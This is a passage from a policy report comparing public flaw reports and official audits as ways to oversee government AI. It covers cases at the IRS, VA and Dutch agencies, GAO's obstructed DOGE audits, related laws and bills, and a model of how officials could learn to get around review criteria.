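Next, the auditors collect evidence. For example, GAO wanted to know whether staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025, had entered personnel systems at the National Labor Relations Board. GAO read the access request forms to see what the staff had permission to do, interviewed the employees who granted access, and checked the sign-in logs to see whether the staff had used it.

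The easiest thing to check about an AI system is whether the agency kept records of its own tests. Checking whether the model's answers are right takes much more work. Auditors of a benefits model could draw 400 decisions at random, including approvals that nobody complained about, and have experts decide each case again. If the experts disagreed with 20 of the decisions, the auditors could estimate an error rate of 5%, give or take about two points. But in recent audits of government AI, auditors have mostly checked records and safeguards.

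Finally, the agency sees a draft and replies. The auditors then publish their findings and recommendations, usually with the reply attached, and later check whether the agency has done what it promised.

### Missing records at the IRS

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, published a report on the agency's AI on September 28, 2026. IRS managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data behind their high-impact uses. When the auditors looked for proof, they found documents describing numerous test procedures in one of five cases and no test documents in the other four (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

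IRS officials admitted that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made this a priority. The agency agreed to standardise its checks and said it had already done so. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) adds that the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the White House budget office's deadline.

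A missing document doesn't prove that the data was bad. The staff may have tested it well, but nobody can check or repeat a test that left no record. An outsider could have requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and, if told honestly that most of them didn't exist, would probably have concluded that nobody had done the tests. The auditors could ask the staff, and reached a milder and probably more accurate conclusion.

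Outsiders could have found more of what the same inspector general reported about the IRS's chatbots in June 2026. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) describes the risk that incorrect answers will lead taxpayers to file incorrect returns. Anyone who knows tax law can question a public chatbot and check its answers. But questioning the chatbots would not have revealed that the IRS's own data on their performance was unreliable, so the agency couldn't tell whether they worked. The auditors found this too, according to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026).

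### No mention of AI in the safety reports

The clearest example of a fault that reports missed comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In October 2025, its inspector general's office (VA OIG) began to review the clinical use of two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Staff can enter patient information into both and copy the output into medical records.

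VA did not classify either chat tool as high-impact, so neither needed the seven safeguards. Its AI leaders compared the tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text, such as a draft record of a patient's visit. VA was also testing a tool that drafts notes from recorded visits, and it classified that one as high-impact. Staff were using the chat tools for much the same job. The inspectors counted 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

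The inspectors then searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI, according to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

This lack of reports is hard to take as good news. The review cites a study in which 1.5% of what a model wrote in clinical notes was made up, and 44% of these fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. If VA clinicians drafted only 10,000 notes a year with the chat tools, each with 20 sentences, and the same rates applied to each sentence, the drafts would contain about 1,300 serious fabrications. Clinicians would catch many of them, but they should have reported some of those as near misses.

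A more likely explanation is that the reporting system didn't show which errors involved AI. The form had no category for AI, although VA's patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025. Someone reporting a wrong dose might not know, or think to mention, that a chat tool had written the note. VA also had no way to tell afterwards which records staff had written with AI.

A doctor could have noticed a bad summary and reported it, but an outsider couldn't have searched the safety reports, and a patient who reads her own record can't tell whether a model drafted it. The most important finding was the absence of reports, which only someone with access to the whole system could have discovered.

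The inspectors interviewed leaders and read documents, but they left an important gap by not testing the tools' answers or comparing AI-written notes with patients' histories. They showed that VA couldn't know whether the tools had hurt anyone, but they did not show that anyone had been hurt. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts, with prompts that colleagues had reviewed and tested, a step VA did not require of its clinicians.

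The inspectors published an early warning, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on January 15, three months after they started, and sent it to six congressional committees and subcommittees. VA then gave its patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting form. The full report followed in June. VA accepted two of its three recommendations outright and the other in principle, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. If VA meets that date, clinicians will have complete rules 15 months after the first warning.

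### Algorithms in the Netherlands

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined individual systems more closely in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It chose nine algorithms that were in use at the time, looking for a large effect on citizens and a high risk of careless use. It also wanted a mix of simple and complex systems from different parts of government.

Three of the nine audited algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police used a system to predict where crime would happen but hadn't checked it for bias. The office for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges passport photographs and couldn't verify for itself that the results were correct. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

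Outsiders could have found part of this. If the photo software rejected dark-skinned applicants more often, some of them might have noticed and compared their experiences. But an applicant cannot tell who inside an agency can open its database, and an unauthorised change to her file would look like an ordinary mistake.

The auditors could also clear a system, which can't be done from complaints. They found that the software deciding whether people are medically fit to drive met every requirement. Auditors can look at the drawbacks of switching a system off, too. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one algorithm, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

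The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so its results don't mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. The auditors also couldn't force anyone to fix the problems. The responsible junior minister acted immediately, but the audit calls the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

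*Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a later study by the Netherlands Court of Audit, covered more systems in less depth. The Court asked 70 government organisations about their AI and received details of 433 systems. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of them, and only 5% were in the public algorithm register, so an outsider who relied on the register would have known about roughly 22. However, these were the organisations' own answers, and the Court warned that they had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

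In February 2026, Dutch justice ministry inspectors criticised error-ridden algorithms that the probation service uses in some 44,000 cases a year to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Prisoners could hardly have reported such a fault, because if a formula gives a man a 60% chance of reoffending when the right figure is 40%, nothing he later does will prove it wrong. The inspection was part of a wider study that followed the scandals over childcare benefits and student loans, so complaints about other systems helped prompt it.

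Parliament can follow up such findings quickly. In May 2026 the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) covered the police algorithm iTrechter in its annual report on the justice ministry. The parliamentary committee for digital affairs asked the Court about that report and others and received answers within three weeks (Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026).

### What experiments show

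None of these audits shows whether agencies behave better when they expect to be audited. Two studies from outside computing do, and the first compares audits directly with monitoring by the public.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some villages, officials learned in advance that government auditors were certain to examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. In others, residents received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also received anonymous comment forms. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what each road should have cost. The difference between this estimate and the village's accounts showed how much money had gone missing.

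Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Public participation made little difference on average. It reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to care about, but not missing materials. As a side effect, officials who expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives.

The difference between wages and materials probably carries over to AI. A claimant has good reason to fight for her own benefits, but little reason to find out whether the model is also failing thousands of strangers. Unlike with roads, however, the threat of an audit might improve an agency's testing and record-keeping more than the model itself. Officials who steal sand know they are doing it and can stop, whereas an agency can't remove a flaw it doesn't know about. Outsiders can also test public models more easily than villagers could measure the sand under a road,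 because a researcher can put the same question to a chatbot 1,000 times.

The second study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that could have been chosen but weren't. Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Because the study compared random inspections with no random inspection, it doesn't show whether the inspectors would have achieved more by answering complaints.

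An inspector can see that a saw has no guard, and once the owner fits one it will probably stay there, whereas a developer may change an AI model a week after the audit. But one repair to a widely used model could protect claimants at ten agencies, while a new guard protects the workers in one workshop. The biggest obstacle to a similar experiment with AI is measurement. The researchers could count injured workers' insurance claims, but VA couldn't count the patients harmed by a chat tool because it didn't know which notes the tool had written.

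### Few systems and long waits

If federal auditors examined 20 AI uses in depth each year, they would need about 22 years to cover the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory alone. By then, agencies would have replaced nearly all of them.

Cost is one reason auditors can't examine more. VA OIG's first memo lists a four-person team and five other contributors. If the four spent half their time on the review for eight months, and each costs $200,000 a year, the bill would be about $270,000. The earlier worked example assumed that an investigation costs $50,000 and a repair is worth $1 million. If the investigation costs $270,000 instead, an audit is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious fault is above 27%. A single alarm, which implied a 17% chance, would no longer justify an audit, although two independent ones would. An audit that covers a whole department's tools may be worth far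 more than one repair.

Delay can also make a finding less useful. For example, face scans spread to many more airports while senators waited for the audit they had requested. The VA inspectors avoided much of this problem by publishing their most urgent finding early, even though a government shutdown had stopped their work for more than three weeks.

### When agencies refuse

Auditors' legal right to see records doesn't guarantee that an agency will hand them over. From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out which computer systems DOGE teams had entered at six agencies, and whether the teams had followed security rules. The audit was about data security, not AI, but GAO would need much the same cooperation to audit an AI system.

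GAO's *DOGE* (2026) mostly describes information that agencies didn't provide. Four of the six agencies gave partial information about the teams' access to more than 23 systems, but GAO couldn't determine what the teams had been able to do in them. The Small Business Administration and VA didn't answer the questions at all. Only three agencies provided any information about their security controls. The Education Department, for instance, supplied the security rules signed by five of its six team members but didn't respond to GAO's repeated requests for the sixth member's.

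Three agencies cited lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding records from GAO. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained of an "undue burden". The top lawyer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO could audit an agency at the request of a ranking member, according to Bracken's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). Two agencies in all challenged GAO's authority, according to DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026).

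The lawyer's objection is the most serious for oversight. Ranking members and other Democrats had requested the audit, and an audit request is one of the few tools the minority party has. GAO replied that it had ample authority and had routinely obtained such information in the past. GAO can sue for records, but a judge dismissed its best-known suit, over Vice President Cheney's energy task force, in 2002.

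By the time GAO published its report, the temporary organisation at the centre of DOGE had been closed for 12 weeks. GAO had also met a refusal in an earlier review of DOGE, published in August 2026. It couldn't verify that all staff had completed steps meant to prevent conflicts of interest, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*.

An agency's refusal to be audited may be evidence of a serious fault. Suppose agencies with a serious fault refuse an audit 60% of the time, and other agencies refuse 30% of the time. A refusal then doubles the odds of a fault, raising its probability after an alarm from 17% to about 29%. But if agencies refuse on principle, whatever the state of their systems, a legislator learns nothing from a refusal.

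GAO found much more at the Treasury, where it had better access. The bureau that makes most federal payments had implemented only five of the 14 security controls GAO examined. It had also accidentally given a DOGE employee the power to change and delete data in one payment system, although GAO found no sign that the employee had changed anything. An employee had also sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval, according to MeriTalk's *DOGE access to Treasury payment systems created IT security risks*. Outsiders could have suspected these problems, but they could not have established that they existed. Even so, five months later the bureau had not carried out any of GAO's six recommendations.

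At the labour board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered any of the personnel systems between April 16 and July 25, 2025. GAO left the earlier weeks to the board's own inspector general.

### Dismissing the auditors

An administration can also remove the auditors themselves. The more than 70 federal inspectors general, who together have over 14,000 employees, traditionally keep their posts when a new president takes office. President Trump dismissed 17 of them in one night at the end of the first week of his second term, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. In February 2025 he also dismissed the inspector general for the foreign aid agency USAID, who had just published a report on the harm done by the administration's funding freeze and mass firings there.

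Several of the dismissed officials sued. A court refused to reinstate them immediately. In May 2026, Eichenthal and colleagues expected the case to take years. They want Congress to consider fixed terms, protected budgets and a rule that a president can remove an inspector general only for good cause.

The offices have kept working. VA's inspector general, Michael Missal, was among the 17 dismissed, and his former office still published its critical review of the chat tools. The dismissals may have done more harm by discouraging new audits. Inspectors general largely choose their own subjects, so one who fears dismissal can audit the travel budget instead of the agency's favourite AI system. He then has no finding to suppress, and nobody outside the office will know he avoided the subject.

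Outside reporters are safer from this threat because a president can't dismiss a university researcher or a claimant. The table compares the two kinds of oversight more fully.

| | Outside flaw reports | Official audits |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Potentially any system, but thin where people don't know that an agency uses AI or don't complain | Few systems, including some that outsiders can't see |
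| Type of fault found | Wrong refusals, bad treatment and wrong answers from public models | Missing tests, records and safeguards, and mistakes in people's favour if auditors sample them |
| Speed | Sometimes days for an obvious fault, but often years before anyone acts | Three months for VA's early warning, and 18 to 22 months for the audits of DOGE and airport face scans |
| Cost | Low for legislators, because reporters and recipients do most of the work | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars for each audit |
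| Bias | Towards harm that people notice and are able to complain about | Towards faults that show up in documents, and towards subjects that save money |
| Exposure to obstruction | Retaliation against staff, legal threats against researchers and closed complaint offices | Withheld records, disputes over authority and dismissal of the auditor |

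## How could flaw reports and audits be combined?

Auditors can use outside reports to decide where to look, and can also find flaws that the reports miss. Legislators could connect reports and audits in at least five ways. They could let reports trigger audits, have copies of reports sent to GAO or a committee, make agencies respond by a deadline, require regular summaries, and have auditors pick some systems at random. Only the random audits would show how many flaws go unreported. Several laws and bills already contain parts of these designs, but most cover AI developers rather than the agencies that use AI.

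### Reports that trigger audits

An audit like the one at Veterans Affairs might cost $270,000, which is too much to spend on every complaint. In the earlier invented example, outsiders raised alarms about 128 AI uses, but only 22 were seriously faulty. Auditing all 128 would cost about $35 million and fix faults worth $22 million.

The result changes if GAO repeats the test in each report before auditing. Suppose each repeat costs $500 and succeeds for 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. About 21 reports would pass, 20 of them true. Auditing those 21 systems would cost roughly $5.7 million, including the repeat tests, and fix faults worth about $20 million.

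The trigger would have to count independent evidence instead of the number of reports. Claimants would also need a second way to set it off, because they can't supply a repeatable test for a model that runs inside an agency. If several unconnected people described the same problem, GAO could ask the agency to run the test itself.

Even the best trigger would miss the 50 faulty uses in the example that nobody complained about. An agency could also withhold its records from the auditors, as several did when GAO examined DOGE.

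### Copies, answers and summaries

Sending GAO a copy of each flaw report about government AI would take little effort, but the reporting form would also need a field for the agency that uses the system. GAO would be a better first recipient than a congressional committee, which has few people to sort reports and whose chair may prefer not to know about the flaws. GAO could sort the reports and pass the serious ones to one named committee.

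A copy to GAO might also give a contractor's engineer legal protection that a public post wouldn't.

But a copy only informs legislators. To get a response, they would have to require agencies to report by a deadline whether they use the system, whether the flaw appears in their own version, how many decisions it affected, and what they will do about it. This would make tracing much easier, because an agency can look up which models it uses.

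A deadline achieves little if an agency can miss it without consequence, as in the retaliation cases at Homeland Security. A missed deadline could instead automatically trigger an audit, which would at least remove the advantage of staying silent.

Regular summaries would help when complaints are scattered across the country. A quarterly table of complaints by agency and system would put the 60 or so complaints from the earlier House example in one row, making the pattern obvious. The table should also include the number of unchecked reports, because otherwise an office that ignores reports would look the same as one that receives none.

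### Random audits and the reports that never came

Suppose auditors randomly pick 400 of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory and find eight serious faults. They then search the reports that outsiders filed before the audits began and find two of the eight. The estimated reporting rate is 2/8, or 25%.

This estimate is very rough. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%, so outsiders might be missing anywhere from a third of serious faults to nearly all of them. The audits give a more precise estimate of the number of faults. Eight in 400 is 2%, which implies about 72 in the whole inventory, with a range of roughly 30 to 140.

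Auditors need to find more faults to narrow the first range, and they can do this without more audits by looking where faults are common. Suppose 8% of the 445 high-impact uses and just over 1% of the other 3,166 are seriously faulty. The table shows what auditors would find on average with two ways of choosing 400 systems.

| | High-impact uses audited | Other uses audited | High-impact faults found | Other faults found |
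|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every use equally likely | 49 | 351 | 4 | 4 |
| More high-impact uses | 300 | 100 | 24 | 1 |

If outsiders had reported a quarter of the high-impact faults in each sample, the first sample would give a range from under 1% to 81% for high-impact uses, and the second would give about 10% to 47%. The second range is still wide, but it would rule out outsiders reporting most of the serious faults in these systems.

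The disadvantage is a much worse estimate for uses that aren't high-impact. In the second sample, auditors examine only about one in 32 of these, so the single fault they find there counts as 32 in the estimate. The estimated reporting rate for the whole inventory would be 13% if nobody had reported that fault and 60% if somebody had. Legislators who mainly care about high-impact uses can probably accept this. Auditors should still include some of the other uses, because agencies assign the labels themselves and could otherwise keep a system out of the sample by relabelling it.

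Four hundred audits at $270,000 each would cost $108 million, so random audits would have to be much simpler than the one at Veterans Affairs. If auditors had experts decide 100 cases again for each system, at perhaps $20,000 per system, the total would be $8 million. These simpler audits would miss some flaws, and outsiders have probably missed many of the same ones, so the true reporting rate would be lower than the estimate.

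Random audits might also make agencies more careful. With 400 audits, each use would have, on average, an 11% chance of being audited. The Indonesian road experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance, so it doesn't show whether 11% is enough to change behaviour.

### Existing and proposed laws

The table compares two laws with three American proposals. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal body that writes technical standards.

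| | Who may report | Who receives reports | What legislators or the public would see | Whom it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law) | Developers, who must, and the public | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary for the Legislature | Developers of the largest models |
| EU AI Act (law) | Any person or organisation | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Yearly reports from national authorities to the European Commission | Developers and deployers, including agencies |
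| Federation of American Scientists (2024 proposal) | Anyone, voluntarily | Probably NIST | Some public access to the data | AI in general, with no duty to report |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Volunteers | NIST or an outside body | A report to Congress within three years | AI in general, with no duty to report |
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Developers, who must | The Secretary of Commerce | Nothing public, because the bill shields the reports | Developers of designated models |

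SB 53, which became law in September 2025, lets the public report "critical safety incidents", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The emergency office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Its yearly summary covers only incidents it has reviewed, so a report from the public could go unread and be left out of the summary. The first summary is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

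The emergency office or the attorney general can also send individual reports to the Legislature, but neither has to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist would struggle to find out what the two offices had withheld.

Hardly any fault in an agency's AI would qualify as an incident under the law. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that wrongly rejected 10,000 benefit claims would not count. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity.

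An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. Its supporters removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. California therefore has a reporting channel but no audits to find what goes unreported.

The EU's law is much more relevant to agencies. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority can examine a provider's documents, data and source code and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A separate supervisor does this job for the EU's own institutions and can fine them.

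The right to complain doesn't include a right to a prompt answer. RGPD's *Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* quotes the rule that authorities must take complaints "into account", and the article sets no deadline. But under the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, when a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The EU could set a similar deadline for responding to people who complain.

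Under the same amendments, a complaint can prompt the AI Office to use its powers, including inspections, even before it opens a formal investigation. But the office mainly supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It has authority over a deployer only if it belongs to the same organisation as the provider. If an agency buys its benefits model from a company, complaints about the agency go to national authorities.

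The AI Office also refuses anonymous complaints, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. The office has a separate anonymous channel, but only for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. A claimant who fears trouble with the agency that pays her would have to give her name to complain.

Most of the duties agencies could breach don't apply yet. The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, but the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses in fields such as policing, migration and access to essential services until December 2, 2027. Developers and agencies have until August 2, 2030 to make older high-risk systems for public authorities comply, unless they significantly change the design first. If a claimant complains about a benefits model today, the authority may correctly reply that the agency has broken no rule.

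She may also have trouble finding the authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* counted eight countries that had given the Commission a contact point, three of them provisionally, although the deadline was August 2025. The Commission's own list had no entry for the Netherlands, despite the childcare benefits scandal there.

### Bills in Congress

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a national reporting hub. It suggests that NIST run the hub because NIST sets standards and doesn't punish anyone. It compares this with aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. Reporters could give their names only to the hub's staff, and employees would have protection from retaliation.

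Companies will probably report more to a hub that punishes nobody. But the hub could not make an agency answer a claimant, and the plan describes passing reports to the leaders of departments such as Commerce and Defense, not to Congress. The hub would cost $10–25 million a year, about as much as 37 to 93 audits at $270,000 each.

H.R. 9333 takes a similar approach. It would have NIST build a national database of AI flaws and develop norms for when to make a flaw public, according to Quiver Quantitative. Congress would receive a report within three years of the bill becoming law, which is slow given that the federal AI inventory grew fivefold in two years.

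H.R. 9477 is stricter with developers. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in June 2026 to cover dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents in the most advanced models, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Developers would have seven days to report. Each violation could cost them up to $2 million, and each further day of delay would count as a new violation (PolicyRisk, *AI Incident Reporting Act*). A broader draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would also have developers report to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. Congress would learn little from either measure about a flaw that matters only because of how an agency uses the model.

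Two other proposals do deal with agencies. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, would require federal agencies to follow NIST's guide to managing AI risks. One of its three sponsors is Don Beyer, who later called for suspending the air traffic tool. The bill would give auditors a useful common standard, but they couldn't use it to decide which agency to visit.

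The other proposal concerns the Defense Department's own AI. It combines incident reports, the handling of security flaws and protected disclosure, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, which suggests that other agencies could copy it. Of the American measures, it comes closest to a flaw-reporting system for an agency. The department doesn't have to list its AI uses publicly, so staff reports could reveal faults that outsiders couldn't trace to the department.

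### Capture, secrecy and cost

If reports trigger audits, the people who file the best reports get to choose some of the auditors' targets. Those people will often belong to organised groups with money, as in the lobbying over clean air. A vendor, for example, could report only the flaws in a rival's product.

Random audits limit this because lobbying can't affect which audits are drawn. If GAO chose half of its AI audits at random, a group that dominated the reporting channel could steer at most the other half. Legislators still shouldn't try to exclude organised groups. Workers with a union complained to the government far more often than workers without one, so a channel without unions, charities or claimants' groups would receive few reports.

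Security is a better reason for caution. Fraudsters would pay to learn how hidden text can make a false claim look strong, and each additional office that holds a copy of a flaw report could leak it. GAO could keep such reports confidential until the developer has fixed the flaw. But the agency using the AI shouldn't decide which reports to keep secret, since it has a reason to call an embarrassing flaw a security risk. The secrecy should also have an end date, which California's exemption for incident reports lacks.

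The cost to agencies depends mainly on how many reports they have to answer. If they received 2,000 a year and each took ten hours at $100 an hour, the total would be $2 million. If AI tools raised the number to 50,000, the total would be $50 million, and agencies would send everyone the same letter. The duty to answer should therefore begin only after GAO or another recipient has sorted the reports. Even then, the person who has to answer is often the engineer who would otherwise repair the model. Giving agencies a short deadline to say whether they use the system, and a longer one to complete the full investigation, would reduce this problem.

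### Could a later government exploit the checks?

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that a review process designed by a well-meaning government can help a later one abuse its power. An agency that uses AI to make decisions has to show that those decisions are lawful, so it turns vague laws into fixed criteria, and a review process passes or flags each proposed action. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the "alignment surface".

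Officials can learn where this boundary lies by submitting a proposal, seeing what the review flags, and trying again. This process helps an honest government learn how to obey the law, but it can also help a government that wants to use a regulator against its opponents learn which version of the plan will pass.

In the model, each attempt has a chance ρ of passing review and being seriously harmful. A harmful action that passes then has a chance ψ of lasting long enough to matter before somebody reverses it. If officials can make M attempts at each of N review points, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

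1 − (1 − ρψ)ᴹᴺ

Suppose ρ is 1%, ψ is 50%, and officials make 20 attempts at each of 30 review points. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 95%, even though any single attempt will almost certainly fail. If the agency limits officials to five attempts at each point, and faster appeals cut ψ to 20%, the chance falls to 26%.

Standardising the criteria raises ρ, because what officials learn from one attempt helps with the next. Standardisation also usually comes with better records, which make it harder to break the law openly. The table uses invented numbers to show how these two effects can combine after an authoritarian leader takes office.

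| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Disguised abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| High | 15% | 35% | 45% |

The first round of standardisation helps because it stops a lot of open abuse. The second does harm because there is much less open abuse left to stop and disguised abuse has become easier. In Peterson's model, the danger comes from criteria that insiders can learn and reuse. Records that overseers can read always reduce the risk, so Peterson does not conclude that governments should keep worse records.

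A standard form for flaw reports should therefore be fairly safe, since it standardises what outsiders write and gives officials no test to prepare for. A fixed audit checklist is riskier because officials can learn to work around it. Federal agencies have arguably found one way around the rules already, since relabelling a system as not high-impact frees it from the seven safeguards. A government with bad intentions could do this deliberately.

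Peterson suggests limiting how often officials can test a proposal, separating the reviewers from the people who carry out the policy, and reversing harmful actions quickly. Outside reports could speed up these reversals, because the people an action hurts will often notice it first. Random audits also help if auditors change their test questions and don't show them to the agency in advance.

The model is theoretical, and Peterson doesn't estimate any of these chances from data. It also assumes that clearer criteria leave plenty of legal grey area to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that if clearer criteria shrink the grey area quickly enough, more standardisation may never become harmful. The argument is strongest where AI helps to approve important decisions, and weaker where it only gives advice.

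Legislators who accept the argument still need some consistency to tell whether reporting is improving. If auditors change the definition of a serious fault every year, a rise in the reporting rate from 25% to 40% may not reflect better reporting. Auditors could keep the definition fixed and vary only the questions they use to look for faults.
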